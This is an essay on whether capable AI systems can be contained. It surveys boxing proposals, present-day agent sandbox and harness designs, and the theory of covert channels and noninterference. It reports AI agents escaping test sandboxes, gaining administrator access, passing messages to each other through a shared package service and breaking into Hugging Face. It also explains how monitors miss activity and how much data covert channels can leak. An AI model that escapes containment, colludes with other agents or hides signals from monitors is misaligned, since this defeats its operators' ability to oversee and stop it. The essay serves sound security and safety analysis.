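# Could a capable AI system be contained, and what containment assumes about the AI

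## What containing an AI means, and what it takes for granted

AI containment means keeping an artificial intelligence system from affecting anything beyond a boundary its operators have set, whatever the system tries to do. Some writers call it boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three words for the same thing. The boundary might be a restricted program on a laptop, a computer with no network connection or, in some older proposals, an entire simulated world. All of these control the system's surroundings, so the operators don't need to know its goals or trust it.

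Alignment is the attempt to give a system aims that people find acceptable. Containment and alignment can each succeed without the other. A secure box keeps a system with bad aims from doing damage outside it, and a system would hardly need a box if people could be sure its aims were good. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes "capability control" from "motivation selection". The EA Forum's *Capability control method*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes this as the difference between what an AI can do and what it wants to do. Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control: boxing; incentive methods, which make good behaviour serve the system's aims; stunting, which limits its abilities; and tripwires, which shut it down at signs of danger.

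That grouping does not distinguish a weak AI in an open room from a strong AI in a locked one. A later essay, *Option control*, separates them by treating an agent's options as dependent on both its environment and its capabilities, so an overseer can change either. Containment mainly changes the environment, so that fewer of the AI's plans can succeed even though it remains just as capable.

### The vocabulary of a present-day system

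Most of the terms come from ordinary computing. Suppose a programmer asks a language model to fix a faulty program. The model is a file of weights, which are billions of learned numbers that do nothing until suitable software loads and runs them. Each running copy working on one conversation or task is called an instance. Thousands of instances can run from one file at once, and anyone who copies the file can start more elsewhere.

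An instance by itself only produces text. To get the repair done, the programmer needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, stores its notes and carries out the actions its text calls for, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness feeds the results back to the model as new text, and the loop repeats until the job is finished. A model in this loop is an agent, because its outputs become actions.

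Those actions have to happen on some computer, preferably one that holds no sensitive data, so the harness sends the agent's commands to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. In one common design, a program has the operating system switch off certain functions before any risky code runs. A virtual machine separates the agent further from the real computer. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, running on hardware that it may share with others. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside.

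### From the simulated world to the test laboratory

In 1986, before any machine needed to be confined, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people could confine machines of more than human intelligence and study their output. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, thought confinement impractical. In a 1993 essay, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge expected that, over some years of the prisoner's time, one of the prisoner's useful suggestions would also allow the prisoner to escape.

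David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, proposed the most ambitious form of containment. He wanted the "singularity", a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, to take place where it could do no harm. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, lists his four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (ways out from the inside, after the film *The Matrix*), give no external input, and go slow. The systems could do as they liked inside the simulation, even build cleverer successors, while people watched and decided whether to let any of them out.

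Chalmers argued in 2010 that perfectly sealing an AI inside a simulated world was either impossible or pointless. A simulation that nobody observes is useless, but observing it lets out information that affects the observer, and the observer or a colleague can release the AI. An AI that can talk to its observers can tell them about the diseases it would cure if they gave it access to the outside world, and one far more intelligent than humans could work out which messages would persuade them. Forbidding conversation would not be enough, because an AI that had read human texts could model the people watching and behave in whatever way would get it released. So information must not leak in either. But people design the simulated world, and a clever enough AI might infer a good deal about them from the world's quirks.

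It is close to a truism that a useful AI must affect somebody. The argument's other claim, that some message will always persuade the observers, is less secure. It is a claim about human beings, and the evidence Chalmers could cite for it was a set of informal role-playing games, the AI-box experiments, in which a person plays the AI. He was less pessimistic about early systems. He expected a simulated world to let people observe them safely for at least an initial period, and he thought it almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

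Other writers tried to limit the contact between the AI and the people running it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this posed considerable difficulties. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong explains that people remain open to traps and manipulation, or may come to depend on the oracle. He still judged oracles strictly safer than general AIs, with room for further precautions. That seems right when comparing the same system with and without the restriction, but an organisation loses most of the advantage if it carries out every answer unchecked.

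Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, took up the problem directly from Chalmers. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he defined it formally, reviewed the existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from the AI while people benefited from it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he says he thinks long-term secure confinement is unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

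Bostrom's book came next and describes the same difficulty Chalmers had found. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on capability control, defines boxing as minimising the AI's interaction with the outside world, then adds that the AI must interact to be useful and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. An account of the chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also explains that developers must have control methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be too powerful for anyone to restrain.

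*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, shifted the discussion from imprisoning an AI to testing one safely. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system about as able as a person at most mental work. Sensible developers will test an AGI before they use it, but the test may be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues define the containment problem as how to build a container in which people can test an AGI safely and reliably without knowing its goals or abilities. Their *Guidelines* of the following year list what the barriers must prevent the AGI from doing: falsifying the tests, tampering with the monitoring, taking extra resources, hiding dormant copies of itself in a device's built-in software, and breaking into computers on the internet. Several of these can happen entirely inside the laboratory, so they do not consider an air gap sufficient. Disconnecting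 the network does not protect the test results, the monitoring or the hardware.

Although Babcock and colleagues concede that containment is not a long-term solution, they argue that imperfect containers are still worth building. An AGI that had learned human values correctly, and that helped its makers find and fix its faults, would not need a container, but developers very rarely get complicated software right on the first try. Somebody will therefore have to run a system with doubtful aims for a time to find out what is wrong with it. They would contain that system with several different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one does not open the rest, and add detectors so that a failed escape attempt leads to a shutdown.

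Their own survey of the available components limits this argument. Critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at, and they saw no reason to think any would ever withstand a greater-than-human intelligence. Stacking barriers helps if the AI has trouble with each one and somebody notices it trying, but it would do little to hinder an AI that could get through them all quickly and unseen.

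### Four things to fix before the question has an answer

For decades, discussions of containment concerned machines nobody had built. That changed by 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI gained access to the internet during a series of cyberattacks. Whether a capable AI can be contained still depends on how capable it is, how long it must be contained, what work it must do during that time, and what its operators will give up to contain it.

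How hard an AI is to contain depends partly on how capable it is. Babcock and colleagues mention the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, which was easy to contain because it dealt only with a small virtual domain containing few clues about anything else. Yampolskiy, in a later paper on the controllability of AI, separates narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and self-improving systems for this reason, and suspects that partial control will be insufficient in most cases. The kind of ability also matters. An AI that is good at hacking threatens the software of the box, whereas one that is good at manipulation threatens the staff, so a box may be strong against one and weak against the other.

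How long a container must hold depends on its purpose. One used for testing has to last as long as the test. For a group that has not yet built an AGI, Babcock and colleagues ask only that the container hold until the group notices it has made a breakthrough. Vinge was thinking of confinement lasting years. If the AI thinks a million times faster than its guards, as in his example, a week for them is about 19,000 years for it. Nobody knows whether any AI would have such an advantage, but the example shows that a promise to contain a system "for a year" means little without some idea of how much it can do in a year.

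How much contact a contained AI needs with the outside world depends on its task. An AI that answers a few yes-or-no questions needs almost none, while an agent that repairs a company's software needs a lot. Alignment research is the container's main purpose, but it is also one of the hardest jobs to do inside it. To learn what people value, an AI needs information about their preferences, which would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues expect this to weaken any defence that relies on keeping the AI ignorant.

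They distinguish light, medium and heavy containment by cost. Light containment is whatever developers will accept because it is simple and convenient, such as firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines. Medium containment costs more, but within the same order of magnitude. It might mean specialised hardware, real-time outside supervision that operators test with drills, or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment means measures that people have strong theoretical reasons to believe even a superintelligence could not get around. Examples include limiting the AI to a handful of yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, keeping the computation encrypted while it runs, and putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place.

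Heavy containment is the only grade that might hold a superintelligence, but Babcock and colleagues expect developers in a race not to use it, because it would make them fall behind. Proving that such a box could exist would therefore not settle whether developers will put an AI in one.

People give three answers to whether a capable AI could be contained, often with different cases in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, Vinge and (for superintelligence) Chalmers hold that containment is impossible in the long run, which a 2021 paper tried to prove using the theory of computation. Bostrom, and Babcock and colleagues, consider containment a useful supplement to alignment while a system's aims remain in doubt. Others think containment is sufficient if properly built. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* records the frequent claim that a physically isolated and restricted AI would be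 harmless even with hostile aims, but it also calls long-term boxing unlikely.

### Five assumptions

Any box, from a simulated world to a sandbox on a laptop, depends on at least some of the following assumptions.

1. There is a definite thing to enclose. Operators can say what the AI is and where it is. For a present-day agent that means accounting for the weights, every running instance, the harness and any stored notes, which may be on different machines.

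2. The AI's effects pass through known channels. Operators can guard a network cable or a screen because they know it carries messages. Yampolskiy's example of a channel nobody planned for is a processor's cooling fan: an AI that controlled its speed could use it to send Morse code.

3. The AI has only the means and the copies that its operators gave it. Its computing power, its permissions and the number of its instances stay where they were set. Babcock and colleagues expect the opposite pressure from an advanced AI with almost any goal, since more resources and more copies would help with nearly all of them.

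4. The AI cannot change its own code or the code of the box. A tripwire is worthless if the AI has full control of its hardware and can remove it. Chalmers saw one way to make this assumption more plausible: run the AI's processes separately from the simulated world, so that an AI exploring that world would not find its own "brain" there.

5. People can judge what the AI sends out. The operator who reads an answer, or installs a program the AI has written, can tell whether it is safe to use. Babcock and colleagues worry especially about people with no training, who may not realise that plugging in a cable matters.

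The failure of one assumption can cause another to fail. An AI that rewrites the code of its box can open a channel that nobody listed. An operator who misjudges an output may give the AI permissions that the designers withheld, even if the software has no faults.

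## What is inside the box in present-day systems

In most AI agents that companies sell or test today, the agent's commands run inside the box. The weights that produce them are on other computers, and often the harness is too. This complicates the assumption that there is one definite thing to enclose.

### The path of one action

Codex is a coding agent from OpenAI, which publishes the source code of its harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. For example, a programmer might ask Codex to add a diagram to a project's description file.

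1. The harness, which runs on the programmer's computer, assembles a prompt. This contains general instructions for the model, a list of tools the model can ask for, a description of the sandbox's rules, the name of the current folder and the programmer's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to a server, such as one of OpenAI's. Software there turns the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text. The model generates new tokens, and the software turns them back into text.
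3. The resulting text is either a message to the programmer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the input for it. A tool call might be a command to display the description file.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the server.

The loop can go through hundreds of tool calls before the model produces an ordinary message and control returns to the programmer.

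Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, describe a version in which OpenAI runs the loop and the commands as well as the model. The commands run in a container, an isolated compartment on a computer that may hold many others. If the model outputs several commands at once, OpenAI's software can run them in parallel in separate container sessions. Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of approved ones. The container holds only placeholders for passwords, and the proxy substitutes the real ones when a request goes to an approved address.

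Codex also keeps its requests "stateless", meaning each one includes the conversation so far and the server does not have to store the previous request. So while Codex is working, the sandbox contains the files it is changing, but not the weights, which are in a data centre, or the record of the conversation, which is with the harness.

The sandbox doesn't cover all of the agent's actions, because Codex applies it only to its built-in tool for running commands. Users can also connect the agent to MCP servers, add-on programs that give it access to outside data and services, and Bolin notes that these have to enforce their own limits. These servers may also be outside the user's network. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, some MCP connections start in the customer's environment and others start from OpenAI's service. A firewall around the customer's computers wouldn't affect the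 connections that start from OpenAI's service.

### Why developers keep the harness outside

Some developers put the harness in the sandbox along with the commands. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* calls this convenient for prototypes but warns that it puts the software directing the agent in the same compartment as the code it runs for the model. The guide recommends keeping the loop, the approvals and the audit logs on trusted computers and using the sandbox only for work on files and commands. OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* recommends a design in which the trusted side also keeps the credentials and the sandbox receives only the files for the current task.

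Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first put everything in one container but later abandoned that design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the code Claude generated ran in the same container as the tokens (digital keys) that gave access to other services. An attacker who planted instructions in something Claude read, a technique called prompt injection, only had to get Claude to search its own container. With the tokens, the attacker could then start new, unrestricted sessions.

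Giving each token fewer permissions would have reduced the damage. Anthropic objected that this assumes limits on what Claude can do with such a token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter. It moved the harness out of the container, put the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them, and stored each session's log separately.

This separation also makes it easier for agents to recover from failures. If a container fails, Anthropic's harness can start a new one, and if the harness fails, another can resume from the log. One Claude session can use several sandboxes and pass them to other sessions. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* also advertises that a run can survive the loss of its container.

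Keeping the harness outside the sandbox is good engineering, and it mostly helps containment, because an agent that cannot reach its own harness has a harder time tampering with its controls. But it also means that deleting the sandbox does not stop the agent. To stop the agent, an operator has to end the loop and make sure that nothing restarts it from the log.

### Three designs from one company

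In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compared the company's containment designs for three products. The designs enclose different things, largely because the products have different users.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic uses gVisor, a program that handles most of the code's operating-system requests so that few reach the real operating system. The files last only for the session, and nothing runs on the user's computer. The weights, the user's own files and the services the user has connected are outside the container. This is the safest of the designs for the user, but it is less useful because Claude has no permanent workspace and cannot open files on the user's machine. Anthropic's main worry here was protecting its own systems and keeping customers' data apart, which is an old problem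 for any company that rents out computers.

Claude Code, a tool for programmers, has to work on the user's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon stopped paying close attention to these requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox that uses the operating system's restrictions and adds little delay. Commands in the sandbox can read files and write inside the project folder, but they can't use the network unless the user allows it. The harness runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to apply it to each command, so a misleading prompt or a careless click can lead the harness to run a command without it. The design therefore depends on users who can read a command and tell what it will do.

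Containment also depends on the sandbox being in place before anything risky happens. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder, when the boundary was not yet in effect. Anthropic fixed this by waiting for the user's agreement before reading the folder's settings.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic did not think its users should have to judge programmers' commands, so it gave Cowork a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The only parts of the computer it can access are a folder the user picks and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Claude can still damage files in the chosen folder, though users can make the folder read-only or forbid deletions. Users don't have to approve commands, but they have to wait for the virtual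 machine to start.

The first version of Cowork ran both the agent loop and code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this, because no process outside the machine had the authority to grant Claude an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the loop failed too, and Cowork could not show the user what had gone wrong. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's own operating system and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude could keep answering and help fix the fault.

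Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is a fair claim about the code, but it is less clear for the system as a whole, because a process outside the machine again acts on the model's output, and much now depends on which actions that process will carry out. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Tool calls to these servers therefore act on the real computer, however strong the virtual machine is. Anthropic treats the servers like any other software a user might install and leaves companies' administrators to decide which to allow.

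Even the original, sealed version of Cowork did not contain the model, because the weights were always outside the virtual machine. Cowork cannot work without calling Anthropic's servers, so the virtual machine had an opening to them from the start, and data later leaked through it. The change moved the loop outside the virtual machine as well.

### Where the boundary could go

If an agent's parts are in several places, operators have to choose which parts to put inside the boundary. People who disagree about what makes up an AI's identity might choose differently, but operators can start with the more practical question of what each boundary would stop.

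The smallest boundary encloses a single running program, or process. Programming tools commonly use this kind of boundary on users' own computers. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's survey, describes similar designs in four such tools. Cursor lets its agent write in the open project and a temporary folder, but the agent needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI's Codex also turns the network off by default. When the survey appeared in February, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI had sandboxes too, but users had to switch them on.

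A sandbox around a process can keep a confused agent from overwriting the wrong folder or sending out a password. It is weaker against an agent that attacks the operating system, because every process on the computer shares the same kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. Programs make requests to the Linux kernel through about 340 system calls, and a flaw in any call the sandbox permits could let the agent escape. Ordinary containers have the same weakness. According to shayon.dev, the Linux feature that separates them limits what a program can see but does not protect the kernel. gVisor reduces the kernel's exposure by handling about 200 of the calls itself and using only about 70 of the real kernel's calls.

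The next boundary encloses one machine, usually a virtual one. On 1 July 2026 the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a talk comparing the options, which the technology news site The Stack reported later that month. He favoured microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that each have their own kernel. An agent that took complete control of a microVM's kernel would still need a second flaw, this one in the much smaller body of software that runs the virtual machine, to control the physical computer. Bhardwaj claimed only that this made escape much harder, not impossible.

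A virtual machine does not secure the services that operators allow it to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a set of cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first reported that the agents had escaped through a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and The Stack concluded that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. OpenAI's August technical report complicates that conclusion, because it shows that the sandboxes' isolation had also failed. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their test sandboxes. OpenAI had set the network boundary separately from the container, so its network controls still blocked one of these agents from the internet until the agent exploited a flaw in the package service.

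A wider boundary encloses a cluster, a group of computers that operators manage as one system. It can limit the damage when a single machine or service fails. Since July, OpenAI has required high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. The company wants few or no paths out even if an agent takes over an entire cluster.

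A cluster boundary does not protect anything in the cluster from agents that are also inside it. OpenAI meant to keep most of its test agents apart, but they found ways to leave each other messages on the shared package service (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). None of those messages had to cross the cluster boundary. Agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines, so the people running the internal barriers had to compete with the agents for control of those barriers.

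An operator could instead try to hold everything within the company's network. This would protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, but not the company's own research systems, test results or stored passwords. It also would not suit many of the products that companies sell. Claude Code and Codex run their commands on customers' computers, outside the developers' networks, and Anthropic's hosted agents can work in customers' private clouds.

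The last candidate is every place where the weights are stored. This boundary matters most if the worry is that an AI will escape permanently or be stolen, since a stolen copy can run anywhere. OpenAI had to find this boundary quickly. According to its technical report, by 23 July the company had shut down all work using the family of models responsible for most of the attack and locked down their weights. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family, which had seen little use. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. Even with full authority over its own weights, OpenAI took days to account for all of them. Nobody could list every copy of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, because anyone can download one.

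Securing the weights does little to limit what running instances do elsewhere, and it does not undo what they have already done. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found access material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Securing the earlier model's weights would not have removed that material.

Whether an AI has escaped can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a test version of its Claude Mythos Preview model, told by a simulated user to break out of its sandbox, had reached much more of the internet than the operators intended. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes the model as having broken out of its container. It also cites Anthropic's qualification that the sandbox computer was separate from the system holding the weights, and that the incident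 did not show the model "fully escaping containment". Both descriptions are accurate, because the agent's commands crossed the boundary around the sandbox while the weights stayed where they were. An agent that gets out in this way may still be able to attack websites, even though its weights have not moved.

Each of these boundaries serves a purpose the others don't. For an agent that runs commands, the boundaries around the machine and the network matter most from day to day, because they limit what the commands can affect. The boundary around the weights matters most for ending an incident, because it determines whether anyone can start the system again.

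### What the operators can no longer see

A strong boundary also makes it harder to monitor what happens inside. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which checks the programs running on employees' computers and the files they open for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams tried Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The software runs on the computer's ordinary operating system, but the virtual machine has its own, so all of Claude's activity appears as one opaque process. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

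A company could put a monitor inside the virtual machine, but code that took control of the machine could switch the monitor off. Anthropic's own restrictions in Cowork have the same problem. Only two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest operating system, so only those two would survive if an agent took complete control of that system.

Anthropic had run into the visibility problem earlier with its hosted agents, when the harness and the sandbox shared a container. Its engineers could see only the stream of events coming out, in which a harness fault, a lost network message and a dead container all looked alike. To tell which had happened, an engineer would have had to go into the container, which often held a customer's data.

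Keeping the harness outside the sandbox gives operators a better place to monitor the model. Every tool call passes through the harness, so a monitor there can read each call even if the sandbox is sealed. OpenAI has monitors that also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but it was assessing its own product and already knew what to look for. A monitor at the harness reads each command and its output, which may reveal little about a program that the command leaves running.

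The boundary can supply some of the missing information. CoSAI recommends that the boundary raise an alarm whenever it blocks something, and that operators keep the record of these alarms where the agent cannot write to it. Otherwise an agent might try to escape many times without anyone knowing until it succeeded.

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's later report shows that it had some monitoring of the test environment beyond its recordings of the model's output, although Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, had told The Stack in July that it seemed to have had none. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

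## How isolation is defined, and how information leaks through shared hardware

Designers who guard only the channels they thought of can easily leave a gap like the package service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Computer scientists were studying this problem decades before there were AI agents to confine, and their work is a good way to test the assumption that an AI's effects pass through known channels.

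### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, such as a firm that uses another company's program to work out its taxes. The operating system can keep the program away from files the firm hasn't given it, but it is much harder to stop the program from passing the tax figures to the company that wrote it. Wrong answers would at least be evidence of a problem, but Lampson observed that a leak usually leaves no sign.

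He wanted a method of confinement that would work on any program, including one written to defeat it. He accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, as long as they could not leak. He sorted the leaks he could think of by the kind of channel they use:

- Storage channels are places where the confined program can leave something for another program to read, such as a file in its owner's folder. Some are less obvious. Many systems refuse to open a file that another program is using, so a program can send a signal just by keeping a file open or closing it.
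- Legitimate channels carry output that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, because the program could encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
- Covert channels are things that nobody meant for communication at all. A program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can detect this from changes in its own speed.

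In these terms, the agents' message board was a storage channel, and the cooling fan in Yampolskiy's example would be a covert one.

Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This prevents leaks if the program also keeps no memory between runs. But he thought the rule quite impractical, because a program needs the operating system even to read a file or get processor time, and those requests can themselves become signals.

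Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. Otherwise the tax program could hand the figures to an unconfined helper, which could send them out. The helper may call other programs in turn, so every program in the chain has to be confined until the chain reaches software the customer trusts. He called this rule transitivity. For an AI agent, it covers every tool, add-on server and package service the agent can use, so operators have to put each one inside the boundary or have good reason to trust it.

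The condition about memory is also hard for agents to meet. A model's weights usually stay the same between tasks, but many harnesses save notes and logs, where an agent could leave information for a later session with more access.

The operating system is too central to confine, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if it blocks every channel through which information could leak. Lampson doubted that anybody could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He argued that a trustworthy operating system is possible, but he assumed that his own list of example channels was complete, and he called this only a plausibility argument.

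Lampson was more confident about closing a channel that somebody has already found. In what he called masking, the customer decides in advance what the program may put into the channel, and the operating system enforces the decision. The system might slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses, so that the load on the computer looks the same whatever the data. This can use a lot of computing resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage could use fewer by limiting how fast the channel carries information.

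### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a definition of isolation, called noninterference, that does not need a list of channels. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees.

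Suppose that two users, A and B, share a computer, and A must not be able to send B anything. Let w stand for any sequence of commands that A and B might give. Let P(w) be the same sequence with all of A's commands deleted, and let out_B(w) be what B sees once the computer has carried out w. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible w,

out_B(w) = out_B(P(w)).

In other words, B can never tell whether A has used the computer at all.

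Now suppose the disk has room for just one more file. A saves a file, and then B tries to save one and gets the message "disk full". Without A's command, B would have got "saved". The two sides of the equation differ, so A interferes with B, even though B cannot open any of A's files. A could use this to send B one bit, by saving a file for "1" and doing nothing for "0". An administrator could fix this by giving each user a separate share of the disk. B's messages would then depend only on B's own files, and the equation would hold for every sequence of commands.

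In AI containment, A is the AI and B is everyone outside. Noninterference would rule out all of Lampson's channels, including any that nobody has thought of. But it would also rule out a useful AI, because people outside would see what they would have seen if the AI had never run. This is the formal version of Chalmers's point about a simulation that nobody observes. Operators need at least one exception, such as an answer that a reviewer reads before anyone acts on it, so they can require noninterference only for everything else. Later versions of the definition allow an approved intermediary of this kind.

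If A is instead the outside world and B is the AI, the equation means the AI can learn nothing from outside, which was another of Chalmers's rules.

### How much a faint signal can carry

Fixing bugs does not get rid of covert channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. The "disk full" message is a good example, since users need to know when their files have not been saved.

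A covert channel requires a sender that can change something and a receiver that can detect the change and interpret it. For example, a sending program might compute heavily during one short interval to send a 1 and sit idle during the next to send a 0, while a receiving program times its own work. Other programs on the computer also affect the timing, so the receiver will sometimes misread a bit. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code still gets the message through reliably, however small the sending program's effect on the computer, unless that effect is zero.

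The simplest code is repetition. If the receiver misreads one signal in ten, the sender can send each bit three times, and the receiver can go with the majority. The receiver then gets fewer than 3% of the bits wrong, at a third of the speed. Longer and cleverer codes waste much less time. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, gives the best rate that any code can reach. For a one-bit signal that the sender can send every t seconds and that the receiver misreads with probability p, the capacity in bits per second is

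C = (1 − H(p)) / t, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy H(p) measures how unsure the receiver still is about a signal after reading it. If the receiver never makes a mistake, H(p) is 0 and every signal carries a full bit. If the receiver is wrong half the time, H(p) is 1 and no information gets through, because the readings are no better than coin tosses. At any transmission rate below the capacity C, a long enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes.

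Suppose a channel sends one binary signal every 10 milliseconds with an error rate of 10%. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so each signal carries about 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. At 100 signals a second, the channel carries about 53 bits a second, or 570 kilobytes a day, which is roughly the plain text of a 100,000-word novel. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about five seconds, but it is far too slow to move a large model's weights.

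The formula also gives an idea of what operators gain by interfering with the signal:

| Time between signals | Error rate | Bits per second | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10% | 53 | 570 kilobytes |
| 10 ms | 40% | 2.9 | 31 kilobytes |
| 1 second | 10% | 0.53 | 5.7 kilobytes |
| 1 second | 40% | 0.029 | 310 bytes |

Noise alone is a weak defence. Even if the receiver gets four signals in ten wrong, 31 kilobytes a day can still leak, which is enough for a great many passwords. Making the signal much slower as well reduces the leak to 310 bytes a day, but that would still be enough for several encryption keys.

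These figures are for an idealised channel. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, and that the two programs are perfectly synchronised. On a real computer, the load comes in bursts and programs drift out of step, which makes sending data harder. But a receiver that measures each delay precisely may get more than one bit from it.

### What a proof about software leaves out

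Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on Goguen and Meseguer's paper, breaks the work of mathematically proving noninterference into stages. People determine what security a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the computer system, and then verify that the requirement holds. The proof is therefore about the model, and it applies to the real machine only as far as the model matches the machine.

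The shared disk shows that a proof of isolation can be correct for a model while the real system still leaks information. After the administrator has divided the disk, the proof that A does not interfere with B is correct, but the model includes only commands and messages, not how long they take. A real disk may have to finish A's request before it starts on B's, so B waits longer when A is busy. If B can measure the wait, A can send it signals again.

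The designers could add time to the model, so that what B sees includes when each message arrives. The proof would then rightly fail. They might respond by reserving fixed periods for each user and proving noninterference again. The new proof would assume that the disk finishes its work within those periods, whatever the other user has been doing. The designers can keep improving the model this way, and each improvement closes a real channel, but the proof always depends on a description of the hardware that somebody has to check by other means.

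A secure design can also lead to an insecure program. Engineers often start with a simple description of a program and add detail in steps. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that established techniques for doing this work well for safety properties, which forbid some particular bad behaviour, but tend not to preserve security properties. For example, a design might allow a program to list B's files in any order. A program that changes the order according to what A is doing would fit that design but leak information about A.

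Proofs are still worth having, because one that covered a sandbox's software would remove most of the ordinary flaws that worried Babcock and colleagues. An AI would then have to find a physical effect that the proof's model left out and learn to use it, which is probably much harder than exploiting a bug.

### The circuit that picked up radio signals

An experiment in evolving electronic circuits shows how the people who build a system can overlook physical effects in it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate. Oscillators usually use a capacitor for timing, but Layzell wanted to do without capacitors because large ones are difficult to put on a chip.

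The experiment aimed to produce a circuit with an output of 25,000 cycles a second. The hardware was ten transistors and a circuit board of switches that could connect them in many ways. A computer chose sets of switch positions, tried them on the real board and scored each resulting circuit. It then combined and altered the best ones to produce the next generation.

A random arrangement of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so at first the computer had almost nothing to select from. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and gave a larger reward for a steady frequency close to the target. With this scoring, ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

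Some circuits, however, scored well without oscillating properly. An oscilloscope showed that they produced a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The circuits had used the metal tracks printed on the board as an aerial. They earned good scores because the radio signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds that scoring took.

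The radio was one of several surprises. In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because it was part of their electrical path. Some of the evolved oscillators worked well until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain the oscillators that did work. They built a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate, so their model left out something essential even for ten transistors.

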